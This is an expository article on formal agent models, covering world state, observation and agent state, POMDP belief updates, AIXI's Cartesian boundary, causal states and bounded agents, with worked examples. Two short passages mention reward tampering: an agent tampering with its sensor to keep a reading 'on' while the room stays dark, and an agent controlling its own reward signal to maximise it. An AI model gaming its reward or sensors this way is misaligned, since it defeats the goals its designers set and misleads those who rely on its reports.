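# The boundary between agent state and observation in formal models of agents

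## What are world state, observation and agent state?

In the theory of decision-making, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions in response, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a robot or a person. Its environment, or world, is whatever it acts on. Most mathematical models of agents and their environments come from reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn to collect a numerical reward, and universal induction, which studies ideal prediction and planning when the environment could be any computable process.

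A model of this kind must define three quantities. The *world state* is everything about the environment that, together with the agent's actions, determines what happens next in the environment (or the probabilities, if the world involves chance). The *observation* is the signal the agent receives from the environment at one time step. The *agent state* is whatever the agent retains from its past and uses to choose its next action.

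Authors use the word "state" on its own for any of the three, which can mislead readers. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of a teaching guide to reinforcement learning, warns that the usual notation makes the agent's action depend on the state, when in practice the agent has only the observation to go on.

### The interaction loop

The agent and the world take turns. One round goes like this:

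1. The world is in some state s.
2. It emits an observation o. The probabilities of the possible observations depend on s, and may also depend on the agent's last action.
3. The agent combines o with what it already had in store and arrives at a new agent state x.
4. From x it picks an action a, possibly with some randomness.
5. The world moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the next round begins.

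Step 4 does not refer to s. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) describes the environment state as "in general private from the agent", so the agent may benefit from building its own state.

Information can drop out of this loop at two points, so a modeller has to draw two boundaries. The boundary between world state and observation determines what information reaches the agent, and a better camera would move it. The second boundary, between observation and agent state, determines what the agent keeps, and would move if the agent had a bigger memory.

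Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give an example in which the world state, the observation and the agent state all differ. An agent runs a service station with room for one customer, and at each step chooses fast or slow service. A customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 a step and always finishes within the step; slow service is free and finishes with probability one half. The agent observes only whether a customer arrived and whether one left. A step with no arrival and no departure therefore looks the same whether the station is empty or a slow job is still in progress, so the agent uses arrivals and departures to keep a record of whether a customer is present. The world state also includes the station's reputation, which slow service damages, because the chance of a new arrival depends on the longest service time among the last dozen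 customers. Neither a single observation nor the agent's record includes this reputation, but it still affects earnings. Always serving fast earns $0.50 a step on average, the maximum possible, yet two simple agents that started with slow service never switched away from it.

Robotics engineers also distinguish world state from observation, and observation from agent state. The survey *Agentic Robotics* (2026) treats selecting the information that reaches a robot separately from maintaining the robot's memory. It also describes a case that the simple loop leaves out, in which a robot retrieves a detail from its own memory without making a new observation.

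### Histories, policies and the Markov property

The *interface* between agent and world consists of the set of possible actions and the set of possible observations. The *history* at time t is the sequence of all actions and observations up to that time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) writes it as Hₜ = (A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ), with the agent moving first. Other authors let the world move first, which makes no substantive difference. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every action, given each history.

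In some environments the history hardly matters. If the agent picks one of several biased coins to flip, the chance of heads depends only on the coin it just picked. Lu and colleagues give an example where the history does matter, an agent that answers questions by text message. If somebody asks how to replace a light bulb and the agent asks about the wattage, the likely replies depend on the whole conversation so far.

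A formal model can describe the whole interaction without mentioning world state. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment as a function from a history and an action to probabilities of the next observation, and an agent as a function from a history to probabilities of the next action. Under these definitions, an agent is a policy. The two definitions are nearly symmetric, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) makes the symmetry exact, so that swapping the roles of actions and observations turns an environment into an agent. AIXI, the idealised agent of universal induction, also plans from histories. A hidden world state is therefore an extra assumption about what produces the observations.

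Agent state comes in for a more practical reason. Histories grow without limit, and a real machine cannot store and reprocess all of its past at every step. Lu and colleagues therefore let the agent's actions depend on the history only through an agent state X, which the agent updates by a fixed rule:

Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁)

Here U stands for any random draw the agent makes. The designer decides what the agent keeps by choosing the rule f. For example, f can append every new action and observation to X, which keeps the entire history, or overwrite X with the latest observation, which keeps only that observation.

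A sequence of states has the *Markov property* if, given the present state and action, earlier states and actions add no information about the next state. In symbols, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ). Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. For a ball in flight, position and velocity together approximately have the property, but a still photograph lacks it because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. World states have the property by construction, and observations usually lack it.

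### MDPs and POMDPs

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the simplest full model of the loop. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set S of world states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. The effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always observes the current state exactly, so observation and world state coincide. Once the agent knows T and R, it needs no memory, because the current state contains everything relevant to choosing an action.

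A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds a set Ω of observations and an observation function O to a Markov decision process. The agent no longer observes the state directly.

| Component | What it is | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible world states | The list, but never the current entry |
| A | The possible actions | The list, and its own choice at each step |
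| T(s, a, s′) | Probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ | The rule, if it has a model; otherwise it must learn |
| R(s, a) | Expected reward for action a in state s | The rule, on the same condition |
| Ω | The possible observations | The list, and one observation at each step |
| O(s′, a, o) | Probability of observing o when action a has led to s′ | The rule, on the same condition |

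The table separates two meanings of "seeing" the world, knowing how it works and knowing its current state. An agent may have the first kind of knowledge without the second. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model, so their agent knows every rule in the table and lacks only the value of s. A reinforcement learner typically starts without knowing the rules either.

In the standard POMDP, an action may depend on past actions and observations but not on past rewards, yet learning algorithms routinely use rewards. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) explains that work on learning in POMDPs tacitly counts the reward as part of the observation. Work on universal induction does this explicitly, and calls an observation together with a reward a *percept*.

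An agent that cannot see the world state has to remember something about the past, because places that look identical may call for different actions. If a robot in an office building uses a fixed rule to choose each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same and can go round in circles forever. Some randomness helps it to escape, but Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best policy that uses only the latest observation can perform arbitrarily badly. In a POMDP with a known model, the standard approach is to remember a *belief state*, a probability distribution over world states computed from the history.

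### A light and a sensor

In a simple example, a light is either on or off and never changes. The agent cannot see the light, but it has a sensor that reports "on" or "off" at each step. The sensor is right 80% of the time whether the light is on or off, and its errors are independent of each other. Before any reading, the agent believes the light is on with probability 0.5.

The sensor now reports "on". Bayes' rule compares the two ways in which this could have come about:

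- The light is on and the sensor is right: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The light is off and the sensor is wrong: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The new belief is the share of the total that belongs to "light on", 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second "on" reading updates the belief from 0.8. The two products are now 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the belief rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

Each "on" reading multiplies the odds in favour of "on" by four, and each "off" reading divides them by four. Two "on" readings therefore take the odds from 1 to 4 to 16. If the third reading is "off", the odds fall back to 4 and the belief returns to 0.8. The order of the readings does not matter, and the agent could discard the sequence and keep only the number of "on" readings minus the number of "off" readings.

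Cassandra and colleagues found such a counter in a better-known puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, which slightly reduces its reward and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Under the best policy they computed, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.97 that the tiger is there. It then opens the other door. The agent can carry out this policy by tracking the difference between the two counts, without computing any probabilities.

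The figure of 0.94 for the light depends on the sensor's errors being independent from one reading to the next. If the sensor instead had a 20% chance of having been wired backwards from the start, a second "on" would add no information, and the belief should stay at 0.8. The modeller would also have to include the sensor's condition in the world state, along with the light's.

When the agent's actions change the world, the update gains a step. After taking action a and receiving observation o, an agent with belief b computes a new belief b′ for every state s′:

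b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all the states the world might have been in and gives the probability of each new state after the action. The factor O weights that probability by how likely the observation is in the new state. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the light, which never changes, the sum is the old belief, and the formula reduces to the arithmetic above. If the agent had a switch that always flips the light, pressing it at a belief of 0.94 would change the belief to 0.06 before any new reading.

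Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent's belief depends largely on its actions. A robot stands in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal, and can tell only whether it is on the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a wall stops it at either end. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any of the other three squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares one, two and four. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The belief changed even though the two observations were identical, because the robot also kept track of its actions.

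### Whose state is the belief?

The light is either on or off, and the belief of 0.94 about it belongs to the agent. Cassandra and colleagues introduce the belief state as "a kind of internal state for the agent". Agents can hold different beliefs even when the light and the sensor reading are the same. In *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), the belief is a function of the history and of an initial distribution over states. Suppose several agents see the same single "on" reading. An agent that starts from even odds ends at 0.8, and one that starts from a belief of 0.1 ends at about 0.31. An agent that starts from even odds but wrongly takes the sensor to be 95% reliable ends at 0.95.

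The belief is a useful agent state because, with a correct model, it is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that nothing else in the history would tell the agent more about the current world state. The sequence of beliefs has the Markov property even though the sequence of observations does not, so the agent can treat its belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP and plan in that. The reward in this MDP is the average of the original rewards, weighted by the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the expected reward is genuine. This answer is sound, but it depends on the model being correct, and an agent that overestimates its sensor's accuracy will also overestimate the reward it can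 expect.

*The Bayesian Agent*, an essay on the foundations of reinforcement learning, recommends that an agent's memory consist of this belief, and adds that the standard theory does not distinguish between belief and memory. The distinction is worth keeping because memory can hold less than the belief, as when an agent stores only its latest reading, and can also hold things unrelated to the world state, such as a random number drawn for later use.

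### Why the lines matter

Suppose that the agent must name the state of the light after three readings, and earns 1 if it is right. An agent that sees the light itself is always right. An agent that has the sensor and remembers all three readings does best by choosing the majority reading, and is right 89.6% of the time. An agent that remembers only the latest reading is right at most 80% of the time. The world is the same in all three cases and each agent does the best it can, so whether a behaviour is optimal depends on the boundaries between world state, observation and agent state as well as on the world.

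The boundaries between world state, observation and agent state also limit what a model can express. In the loop above, the world affects the agent only through observations, so the model cannot represent a power surge that wipes the agent's memory. This is a gap for *embedded agents*, whose own state and computation are part of the world they act in. Goals also depend on these boundaries. The goal "keep the light on" refers to the world state, while "keep the sensor reading 'on'" refers to the observation. An agent that can tamper with the sensor could achieve the second goal and leave the room dark.

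## How does AIXI separate the agent from the world?

An agent needs a model of the world to compute a belief state. AIXI is not given one, so it considers every computable environment at once. This requires a strict separation of agent and world, in which actions go into the hypothesised environments and only percepts come out. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction without actions.

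### Predicting with every program

Ray Solomonoff, who published the theory in the 1960s, used computer programs as hypotheses. Suppose a predictor has seen a string x of zeros and ones and must predict the next symbol. Any program whose output begins with x is a possible explanation of the data. The programs run on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer given the right instructions. U reads its program from an input tape, calculates on a work tape and prints on an output tape.

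A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). This is the probability that ℓ(p) tosses of a fair coin would spell out the program, so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior probability of x is the total weight of the programs that explain it:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only the bits that U reads before it finishes printing x. Otherwise it would count the same program repeatedly, with irrelevant bits added at the end.

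The probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next. Infinitely many programs fit any data, but suppose for simplicity that only two fit the data so far, a 3-bit program that prints 1 next and a 6-bit program that prints 0. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9. If the next symbol is 0, the 3-bit program no longer fits and the 6-bit program has all the remaining weight. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. A function that allows this shortfall is called a *semimeasure*.

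Programs can also represent chance. Take the sensor from the previous section, which reports a light correctly 80% of the time. After U reads this rule from its input tape, it can read coin tosses from the same tape and use them to determine when the sensor errs. The programs that begin with this rule and reproduce the data have a total weight equal to the rule's weight times the probability that the rule gives to the data. This is why *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) treats noisy environments as mixtures of deterministic ones.

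Let μ be the true probability distribution of the data, and let K(μ), its *Kolmogorov complexity*, be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff proved a bound on the squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to the next symbol. For binary data and any computable μ, the expected sum of these squares over all time is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ), plus a constant. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected sum is at most about 35 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs, so the differences must shrink to zero. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from this result.

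The choice of U matters little here. If the string q makes U imitate another machine T, then U gives any data at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) times the probability that T gives it, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains. Switching to another universal machine therefore changes the prior by at most a constant factor, which enough data will outweigh.

### Turning actions into inputs

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Marcus Hutter's 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced AIXI by combining Solomonoff's theory with decision theory. The only change to Solomonoff's hypotheses is that each program q receives the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts.

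Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent then reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

The standard notation for such an environment is

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

which stands for the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. The double bar marks a difference from ordinary conditional probability, in which actions count as evidence. Suppose that an agent always chooses its second action by copying its first percept. Anyone who knows the second action can then infer the first percept with certainty, and an ordinary conditional probability would reflect that. The double bar excludes this inference, because the environment produced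 the first percept before the second action existed.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, express this as a condition that every environment must satisfy:

Σₑₜ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁)

The left side sums the probabilities over all possible percepts at step t. The right side does not contain the action aₜ, so the current action cannot change the probability of past percepts. The two sides are equal for ordinary probabilities, and the inequality again allows for programs that stop producing output. A function satisfying this condition is a *chronological semimeasure*.

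AIXI's beliefs about the environment are a mixture of the same form as Solomonoff's:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that output e₁…eₜ when they receive a₁…aₜ

One can also write ξ as a mixture of probabilistic environments ν with weights w(ν). Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show how the weights change after an action a and a percept e:

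new w(ν) = old w(ν) × ν(e | history, a) / ξ(e | history, a)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. The formula has no factor for the probability of the action, so AIXI learns only from the percept that follows an action, not from having taken the action. Agents that also predict their own actions update differently.

### Choosing an action

At step t, AIXI selects its action by this formula, where m is the last step it plans for and rₜ is the reward in percept eₜ:

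aₜ = argmaxₐₜ Σₑₜ maxₐₜ₊₁ Σₑₜ₊₁ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The factor ξ is the total weight of the programs that fit both the actual history and one imagined future. The bracket is the total reward in that future. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step, and each max takes the value of the best action at that point. The argmax returns the best present action itself instead of its value. Programs that contradict the actual history contribute nothing, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* likens the agent to an idealised scientist who begins with every possible environment and discards those that conflict with the data.

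The alternation of max and Σ follows the order of events. In the tiger puzzle of the previous section, listening helps only because the agent can choose a door after hearing the tiger. If all the max operators came first, the agent would have to choose all its actions in advance, and listening would be useless. If all the sums came first, each choice could depend on percepts that had not arrived yet.

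### Where the world state goes

The planning formula contains actions, percepts, rewards and program lengths, but no symbol for the state of the world.

| Item | Its place in AIXI |
|---|---|
| World state | Inside each hypothesised program, on its work tape |
| Observation | Part of the percept |
| Reward | Part of the percept |
| Agent state | The complete history |
| Interface | Sets of possible actions and percepts, fixed in advance |
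| The agent's own computation | Outside every hypothesised program |

Hutter calls complete histories the state space of his model. They trivially have the Markov property, because a complete history contains everything that came before. But no state ever occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn by returning to a state and comparing outcomes. AIXI has to generalise through the programs instead, since a short program that fits one part of the history also makes predictions about the rest.

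A modeller who wants an explicit world state can always add one. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that a POMDP with infinitely many states can represent any environment if its states are the histories. But this means that we can infer little about the world state from the percepts, since the same environment can be described as a world of lamps and wires or as a record of everything the agent has done and seen.

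Reward was deliberately made part of the percept. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) apply the same interaction loop to agents of every kind, and they keep reward outside the agent because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum at every step, which would defeat the purpose of the framework. They concede that reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that in humans the mechanism is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot, which suggests that it belongs inside the agent. They think the most accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, which would read the environment's state and reward the agent. For simplicity, they treat this system as part of the environment.

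### Two programs that no percept can separate

Suppose that an agent has one button. At each step it presses the button or waits, and then receives a reading of "on" or "off", with a reward of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Consider three programs, with lengths far shorter than real ones:

- The *lamp program* (2 bits) stores the condition of one lamp, initially off. Each press switches the lamp, and the reading reports its condition.
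- The *counter program* (4 bits) has no lamp. It stores the total number of presses and outputs "on" whenever that number is odd.
- The *latch program* (3 bits) stores a lamp that the first press turns on for good.

The lamp program has weight 1/4, the latch program 1/8 and the counter program 1/16. If these were the only programs, they would start with 57%, 29% and 14% of the total weight. The agent presses once, and all three programs correctly output "on". It presses again and the reading is "off", which eliminates the latch program. The lamp program now has 80% of the remaining weight and the counter program 20%.

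The lamp program and the counter program output the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions, so each new percept fits both or neither, and the ratio of their weights stays at 4 to 1. But their inner variables differ. After three presses, the lamp program stores "lamp on" and the counter program stores the number 3.

The 80% therefore comes entirely from the lengths of the programs, which depend on the universal machine, and not from any evidence for a lamp. On another machine, the counter program could have 2 bits and the lamp program 4, and AIXI would then give the lamp a probability of 20% forever.

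This does not reduce the agent's reward. In the planning formula, the two programs count as one hypothesis with weight 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, because they predict the same rewards for the same actions. If the agent's goal is to collect reward, a difference that affects no percept is arguably not worth knowing about. That argument is less convincing if the goal is to keep an actual lamp lit, because AIXI could never tell from its percepts whether there is a lamp.

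A POMDP's belief state assigns probabilities to a single set of world states, but AIXI's programs share no such set. If one program has the state "lamp on" and another has the state "3", the formalism neither treats these as alternative values of the same variable nor translates between them. Someone could inspect the programs and decide which variables represent a lamp, but that interpretation would have to come from outside the theory.

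Some differences between programs become visible later. A variant of the counter program that jams at the thousandth press would give the same readings as the lamp program until that press, when the readings would differ. An agent that never presses a thousand times could not tell the two programs apart.

### The Cartesian boundary

AIXI separates the agent from the world with a *Cartesian boundary*, the assumption that agent and environment affect each other only through actions and observations (here, percepts). The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

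In AIXI the boundary involves several assumptions:

- **The world cannot alter the agent's computation.** In the words of Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, nothing in such a universe can "kill a Cartesian agent or modify its processing".
- **The interface is fixed.** The sets of possible actions and percepts never change. If the agent builds a telescope, the images have to reach it through the percepts it already had.
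- **Signals cross intact.** The environment receives exactly the action that the agent chose, and the agent receives exactly the percept that the environment sent. A faulty motor or a noisy camera counts as part of the environment.
- **The record is complete and correct.** The agent never forgets or misremembers a percept.
- **Thinking has no side effects.** The environment waits for the next action, however long the calculation takes, and the calculation consumes no energy and gives off no heat that the environment could register.

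A modeller can relax some of these assumptions by treating parts of a machine, such as a robot's body, sensors and battery, as part of the environment. Hutter discusses a robot whose battery runs flat, and represents its death as zero reward from then on. In this model, the policy still exists and keeps choosing actions, but they no longer have any effect.

### What the boundary makes possible

The strongest reason to accept these assumptions is that the theory then needs few others. Leike lists four assumptions that are common in reinforcement learning: the agent needs no memory to act optimally, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can recover from any mistake, and the environment is computable. He drops all but the last, which he needs only for some of his results. His example of an unrecoverable mistake is a robot driving off a cliff. The theory still requires some technical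 conditions, such as bounded rewards and finite sets of actions and percepts.

The boundary also allows comparisons between very different agents. Legg and Hutter leave an agent's inner workings completely open and define its intelligence by its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, so the measure averages performance across environments, giving more weight to simple ones. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment among many and not an especially simple one. AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure equals expected reward under a universal mixture, which AIXI maximises by definition.

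The main learning result extends Solomonoff's to agents. It assumes that the mixture gives the true environment some positive weight, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the mixture's probabilities for the whole future then converge to the true ones with probability 1, whatever policy the agent follows. This holds even if the environment keeps changing or contains other agents that learn. Leike adds that the agent learns the value of its own policy, meaning the future reward it can expect if it keeps following that policy.

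The proof depends on the boundary. Every hypothesis takes actions as inputs and does not have to predict them, so Hutter can describe them as "pure spectators" in the argument, and the mixture only has to contain the environment. If the hypotheses had to predict actions as well as percepts, this proof would fail, because no program computes AIXI's policy and so no computable hypothesis would describe AIXI's own behaviour correctly.

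### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence theorem covers only predictions about the actions the agent takes. Hutter notes that good decisions also require accurate predictions about the alternatives, which the theorem does not guarantee. An agent that never presses a button can predict perfectly what happens when it waits and still be wrong about what pressing the button would do.

In some environments, an agent also cannot recover from a wrong first action. In Hutter's "HeavenHell" example, the first action leads either to a reward of 1 at every later step or to no reward at all, and a second environment swaps the two outcomes. Whichever action an agent picks, it does as badly as possible in one of the two environments. No agent can avoid this without prior information, so the problem is not specific to AIXI.

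A fairer standard is *asymptotic optimality*, which compares the agent with the best policy from the same history onwards. An agent in "hell" meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. AIXI fails it in some computable environments, as Leike reports from earlier work by Laurent Orseau. Leike proves that another method, Thompson sampling, meets it. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Since this agent has the same boundary as AIXI, the boundary cannot cause AIXI's failure. AIXI explores only when it expects, given its current beliefs, that exploring will increase its reward.

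The choice of universal machine therefore matters much more for AIXI than it did for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. One of its constructions is a "dogmatic" prior, which locks the agent into a given policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. Suppose, for example, that waiting yields a reward of 0.1 per step and pressing a button would yield 1 per step. The prior assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that a single press ends all reward forever, and 5% to the truth. Pressing then has an expected reward of 0.05 per step, so the agent waits. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.1 for waiting, so the agent's percepts never change these probabilities. A predictor with an equally bad prior would recover, because it sees the next symbol whatever it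 guessed.

The optimality results are also weaker than they appeared. Hutter had proved AIXI *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. For any policy, some environment rewards its choices and punishes every departure from them, so no other policy can match it everywhere. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2006 that their intelligence measure depends on the universal machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory, although it might still serve as a gold standard once a machine is fixed.

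AIXI is also impossible to build. Leike shows that it is not limit-computable, meaning that no program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as limit-computable, but this holds for policies that come within any chosen margin of the optimum, not for AIXI itself.

AIXI considers only environments that are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so it has no weight in the mixture. The convergence theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem requires the true environment to have positive weight (a "grain of truth"). Leike describes this as an asymmetry that places AIXI computationally above any environment it can consider.

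## How much of its history must an agent keep?

AIXI keeps its entire history, so different histories always put it in different states. The agent with the light and the noisy sensor needed far less, because it lost nothing by forgetting the order of its readings. What an agent can safely forget depends on what it must use its memory for. Predicting the outcome of anything it might do takes the most memory, while following a fixed routine may take very little.

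### Histories that make no difference

Two histories h and h′ are interchangeable for prediction if they give the same probabilities for what the agent will observe, whatever it does next:

Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′), for every sequence of future actions

A *causal state* is a set of histories that are interchangeable in this sense. The concept comes from computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information.

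The button from the previous section, for example, has two causal states, "odd" and "even". After an odd number of presses, waiting produces the reading "on" and another press produces "off". After an even number, these readings are reversed. No other detail of the history affects the readings. The lamp program and the counter program, which no percept could distinguish, share these two causal states even though their inner variables differ. The definition of a causal state refers only to actions and observations, so it assumes nothing about a hidden world.

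Knowing the rest of the history would not improve the predictions that a causal state gives, and any coarser grouping of histories would predict worse. The current causal state, the next action and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so an agent can keep track of it without going back over the past.

A *predictive state representation* expresses the same idea numerically, describing a history by the probabilities of passing various tests. A *test* is a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, and it is passed if those observations follow when the agent takes those actions. In practice, a designer looks for a few core tests whose probabilities determine those of all the others. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe causal states as the idealised version, in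 which two histories count as the same only if they give every possible test the same probability.

For the light and its 80% sensor, one core test is enough. Let p be the probability that the next reading is "on". It starts at 0.5 and changes as follows:

- After an "on" reading, the new p is 1 − 0.16/p.
- After an "off" reading, the new p is 0.16/(1 − p).

One "on" reading takes p to 0.68 and a second takes it to about 0.76, the value implied by a belief of 0.94 in "light on". But these rules don't refer to the light. The number 0.16 is the probability of reading "off" and then "on", which is the same after every history, so an agent could estimate it from readings alone.

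Causal states differ from world states. The light has two world states but infinitely many causal states, because every additional "on" reading raises p a little. A causal state describes what can be inferred from the history, and there can be many more states of partial information than states of the world. The definition requires the correct probabilities for every sequence of future actions, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have.

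### Three processes, three kinds of state

The causal states above predict observations. Baltieri and colleagues apply the same construction to three processes that share one interface. The *environment channel* turns actions into observations, and the *agent channel* turns observations into actions. The *joint process* is the stream of actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. Two histories may lead to the same predictions about what the agent will do but different predictions about what it will see, so each process has its own causal states.

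In their example, the agent can *reset* a hidden bit, which replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, or *hold* it, which leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit. The example works for any reading error rate below one half; suppose it is 20%, as for the light.

A reset makes all earlier readings uninformative about the bit. The reading that comes with the reset moves the odds that the bit is 1 from even to 4 or 1/4, and each hold brings another reading that multiplies or divides the odds by 4. An agent that can hold any number of times could reach odds of 16, 64, 256 and so on. Each value of the odds gives a different probability for the next reading, so the environment channel has infinitely many causal states.

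Now suppose the agent never holds more than twice after a reset:

| Readings since the reset (including its own) | Possible odds that the bit is 1 |
|---|---|
| One | 1/4, 4 |
| Two | 1/16, 1, 16 |
| Three | 1/64, 1/4, 4, 64 |

Only seven different beliefs can occur, from about 0.02 to about 0.98.

The controller that Baltieri and colleagues analyse has three memory modes, α, β and γ. In α it resets and moves to β. In β it holds, then goes to γ if the reading is 1 or back to α if it is 0. In γ it holds again and returns to α. This controller reaches only six of the seven beliefs, because a belief of 0.02 requires three readings of 0 in a row and the controller resets after the second.

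The agent channel has three causal states, one for each mode, since the mode is all that anyone needs to predict the controller's response to any series of readings. The joint process has five:

- mode α, where the belief is irrelevant because a reset comes next;
- mode β with a belief of 0.8;
- mode β with a belief of 0.2;
- mode γ with a belief of 0.94;
- mode γ with a belief of 0.5.

The two β states show that an observer may have to remember more than the agent does. The controller moves from α to β whatever the reading was, so it forgets the reading that came with the reset. But the next reading is 1 with probability 0.68 or 0.32, depending on that forgotten reading, so anyone who wants to predict the whole interaction has to remember it.

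Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted model of the environment, which covers only the actions the agent might take and returns an error for any other. With this controller, the restricted model has five ordinary states and one error state. They prove that the causal state of the joint process always determines the ordinary state of the restricted model, so the restricted model can never have more ordinary states than the joint process has causal states. The unrestricted model has no such limit, and here it has infinitely many states.

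A model may therefore be small only because the agent tried very little. Someone who learned the restricted model from the controller's records would predict those records perfectly but would not know what ten holds in a row would reveal. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that researchers who look for beliefs inside trained neural networks must establish which of the three processes an internal variable is a state of before deciding whether it is a belief state.

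### Enough to act on

An agent usually needs less of its history to earn reward than to predict its observations. Suppose the sensor's display also shows a digit that runs from 0 to 9 and starts again, and this digit affects neither the light nor the reward. The causal state has to include the digit, because each digit determines the next. An agent that needs only to earn reward can ignore it.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* gives two conditions under which an agent state is good enough, and calls a state that meets them an *information state*:

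1. The agent state and the next action determine the expected reward, so that the rest of the history adds nothing.
2. The agent state and the next action determine the probabilities of the next agent state, again without help from the rest of the history.

The belief about the light meets both conditions without including the digit. An agent can plan with any information state as it would with a belief state, and the resulting policy is as good as any policy that uses the complete history. If the conditions hold only approximately, the loss in performance depends continuously on the size of the errors, so small errors cause only a small loss.

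Checking these conditions requires knowledge of the environment that a learner doesn't have. In practice, designers tend to choose an agent state that the machine has the resources to maintain, then ask how much reward the agent loses by using it.

### A state of limited size

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a *bounded agent* by a finite set of agent states, a starting state, an update rule and a policy. The update rule is like f in the first section, but without random draws, and the policy depends only on the agent state. Everything the agent stores, including what it has learned, is part of its state.

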